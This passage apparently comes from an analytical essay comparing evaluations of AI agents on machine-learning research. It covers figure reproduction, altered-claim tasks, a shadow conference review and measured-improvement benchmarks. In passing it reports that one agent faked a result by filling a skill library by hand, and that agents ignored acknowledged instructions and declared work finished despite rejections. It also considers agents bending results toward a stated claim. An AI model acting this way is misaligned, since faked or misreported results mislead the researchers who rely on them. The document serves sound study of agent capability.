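But a full-size experiment also removes one of the hardest decisions in Replica, which is what the agent can cut while still testing the claim. An agent could do well at full size through patience and sound engineering and still be poor at designing a small experiment that answers a large question.

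### Claims turned around

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the altered tasks, which were meant to be closer to original research. Ten change the data behind a figure and ten change its claim. Falck and colleagues found that Faraday's average score over eight attempts was higher than Codex's on 19 of the 20 tasks. They conclude that, in a weak sense, Faraday "also innovates better", but warn that they never validated the judge on such tasks. They did not report results on these tasks for Claude, the stronger of the two rivals in the main comparison.

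Faraday lost only once, so it must have won at least nine of the ten tasks that kept the claim and changed the data. Its results on this half of the tasks are fairly good evidence that its lead in the judge's scores doesn't depend on remembering one particular experiment. These tasks still test reproduction, though, because the agent reads what the figure should show before it starts.

The ten changed claims are harder to interpret. All of them conflict with what the original paper reported:

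- Adam's bias correction is unnecessary.
- A neural network that compresses images to two numbers is no better than the standard linear method.
- An AI system rarely gets its research ideas to run, and none of the fifty that do run beats the human baseline.
- A self-modifying program keeps rewriting itself more and more often, even after it has stopped learning.
- Rewarding agents for influencing one another adds nothing to a plain communication channel.
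- A physics-based system beats an AI model on most measures of air pollution.
- Pretraining makes a model of crystals worse.
- Machine learning predicts molecular energies no better than standard approximations, however much data it has.
- A drug-screening model handles untested proteins as well as untested compounds.
- A physics-trained network fails when it takes one very large time step.

For at least seven of these, a badly built version of the method would produce the target figure. An undertrained compression network jumbles the classes, a poor crystal model gains nothing from pretraining, and a system that writes broken code rarely gets its ideas to run. A careful agent that gets the method working would produce results that contradict the claim, and could lose points for visual fidelity and claim reproduction worth up to 0.4 of its grade.

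The judge might still give credit for an honestly reported mismatch, but the LSTM rubric gives that credit when the smaller scale caused the difference, and here the likely cause is that the claim is false. The judge also receives a rewritten gold plot that supports the claim. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that a larger collection would need judges that can detect when a result doesn't replicate. A high score on a reversed claim could therefore come from a careful experiment with a good explanation, a narrow choice of settings, or a method that never worked.

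Comparing Faraday's and Codex's existing attempts at the original and reversed versions of a task could help separate these possibilities. Both versions describe the same experimental setting, so a sound agent should get about the same curves from each. If an agent's Adam curves show a benefit from bias correction under the original claim but none under the reversed one, the agent is following the claim. This check needs no new gold plots or expert rankings.

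### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a known result to reproduce. They obtained the main research question from each of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and not yet public. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate, measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm that detects, without the right answers, when a model for tabular data has become much less accurate on new data.

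In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, each agent had to answer one question and write a paper about it, which an author of the original paper then reviewed as a conference submission. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits, open internet access and six days, including a one-day extension.

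Both authors rejected the agents' papers. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the alarm paper scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). Weak programming does not explain the rejections, because the agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and used hundreds of GPU hours, with human help only for harness faults and other logistics. The authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

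The agents dropped those ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. These were weak tests by the definition in the table above, but the agents treated them as strong. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches to the alarm and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat a simpler one, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". It had more than four days left but never looked for another approach.

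The agents did not change course in response to feedback. Each could send drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished PDF, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues later made, such as that the examples were hand-picked. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the internal reviewer might have rejected anything, because it never saw a good paper.

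R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the two agents stopped after spending $1,130 and $1,235, less than half of their model budget. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. They also ignored instructions they had acknowledged. Both agents' papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and one agent never used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool.

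The researchers repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake by spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money moving between ideas and had little left when it began to scale one up. It found a real dataset whose data had changed over time, while the Claude agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. Its experiments were still too small, and its contribution wasn't new.

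Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the results contradicted them. In the figure tasks, by contrast, the best Claude attempt at the Voyager figure filled the skill library by hand. The known target may explain part of the difference, because an agent that knows what its figure should show has a result to fake. An agent working on an open question can satisfy its instructions with a negative result. The agents in the shadow evaluation had to submit a paper, which may have made a negative result even more attractive.

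### How far two rejections can go

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. If agents could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time, two attempts would still both fail about half the time (0.7² = 49%). That 30% was the median forecast for each paper among 12 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand. The detailed records are stronger evidence than the count of rejections, because the same mistakes recurred with different questions, models and harnesses.

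The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions with their own methods. Either fact could have lowered their scores. But only a strong bias would have turned an acceptable paper into a 1 or a 2, and the automatic reviewers, which had no method of their own, made many of the same criticisms.

Interpretation of the logs is more open to bias. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on them. Some core members disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or had simply settled on a conclusion early and stuck to it. Those explanations would call for different kinds of training.

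### Matching an improvement without the recipe

Scoring agents against a measured target avoids the problem of biased reviewers. In October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can discover a training method as good as one that people recently developed. That method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the models had never seen the SDPO paper and had to find their own innovation that gave the same improvement.

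The best attempts achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. If SDPO raised a score by 20 points, for example, the best attempts would have raised it by 3. The task is harder than reproducing SDPO from its paper, and the result doesn't measure how well the same agents would do that.

SDPO is also a demanding comparison because Epoch AI chose it after it had succeeded. Most research ideas don't work, and another group of human researchers with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either. A fair human baseline would need people who started from the same point without knowing about SDPO.

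*ResearchGym* (2026) reports a similar result for an older model. It gives an agent the problem and existing baselines from a published paper but withholds the paper's method. An agent built on GPT-5 beat those baselines in 1 of 15 evaluations.

Immediate feedback helps, but apparently does not guarantee large gains. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent can check any idea there by timing a run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 sped up an already highly optimised program by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, in runs that could cost up to $10,000. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement, though METR considers that estimate very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed,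 whereas someone reproducing a published figure usually has no such ideas to sort through.

METR (2026) also suggests that agents may solve "toy" research problems well without being able to improve heavily optimised frontier algorithms. A scale-down in Replica is often a toy version of the original experiment, so an agent can become very good at building such versions without learning which ideas would still work at full size.

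### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures suggest much faster progress on shorter pieces of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures are self-reported, and OpenAI sells the agents it is measuring.

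Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives a rate of 29% for building environments to train and test models, and repeats OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

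A change in the mix of easy and hard tasks can have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose agents always complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate doubles from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. Giving the March and October agents the same fixed set of tasks would separate the effect of the mix from improvement in the agents.

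Even if the figures are accurate, they mostly concern work that a researcher has already defined. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents are still weak at research judgment and experiment planning. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers said they had developed certain solutions with Codex.

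### Why the results are hard to line up

| Test | What the agent starts with | Feedback during the work | Limit | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faraday at full size | A paper without one figure | Its own results, against the stated claim | Up to 8 hours and 8 GPUs | Rubric judge | Ahead of Claude on 5 of 8 |
| Faraday on altered tasks | An altered paper without one figure | Its own results, against the stated claim | 1 hour on part of a GPU | Rubric judge | Ahead of Codex on 19 of 20 |
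| METR's speedrun | A fast training program | Measured training time | Up to $10,000 | Training time | About 1.5% faster at best |
| InnovationEval | A training problem, without SDPO | Its own experiments | Thousands of dollars of GPU time | Measured gain | 15% of SDPO's gain at best |
| Shadow evaluation | A research question | Reviews by other AI systems | 6 days and $3,000 | Original authors | Both papers rejected |
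| OpenAI's figures | A task from a researcher | Depends on the task | 2–8 hours of human work | OpenAI's own estimate | 46% and 35% completed |

Agents look weaker in the more open-ended tests, but the tests also differ in length, feedback and grading. Their results can't be compared directly, because beating Codex is much easier than satisfying a conference reviewer. Biased graders can't explain the whole pattern, because agents also fell far short of the measured target in InnovationEval. A lack of feedback can't explain it either, since the speedrun gives agents a clear number after every run.

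The models also differ, and most of them have successors. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee. Those tasks differ from open research, so the newer models could still do better in a shadow evaluation than Opus 4.8 did.

Faraday has not taken any of the open tests. Its habit of stopping a coding agent's shortcuts and its practice with short deadlines would probably help there. Its training gives much less reason to expect that it can tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because the test was weak.

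A fairer comparison would vary how much of one paper the agent receives, much as Kim and colleagues did with code. In one group of attempts, the agent would get the paper without its figure. In another, it would get the problem and baselines without the method, and in a third, only the question. The budget, models and experts would stay the same, and the paper would have to be unpublished so that no agent could look up the rest. If Faraday still led its untrained base model after each removal, training on reproduction would have taught it something useful for original research. If the lead disappeared when the method was removed, Faraday would mainly have learned how to reach a result known in advance.
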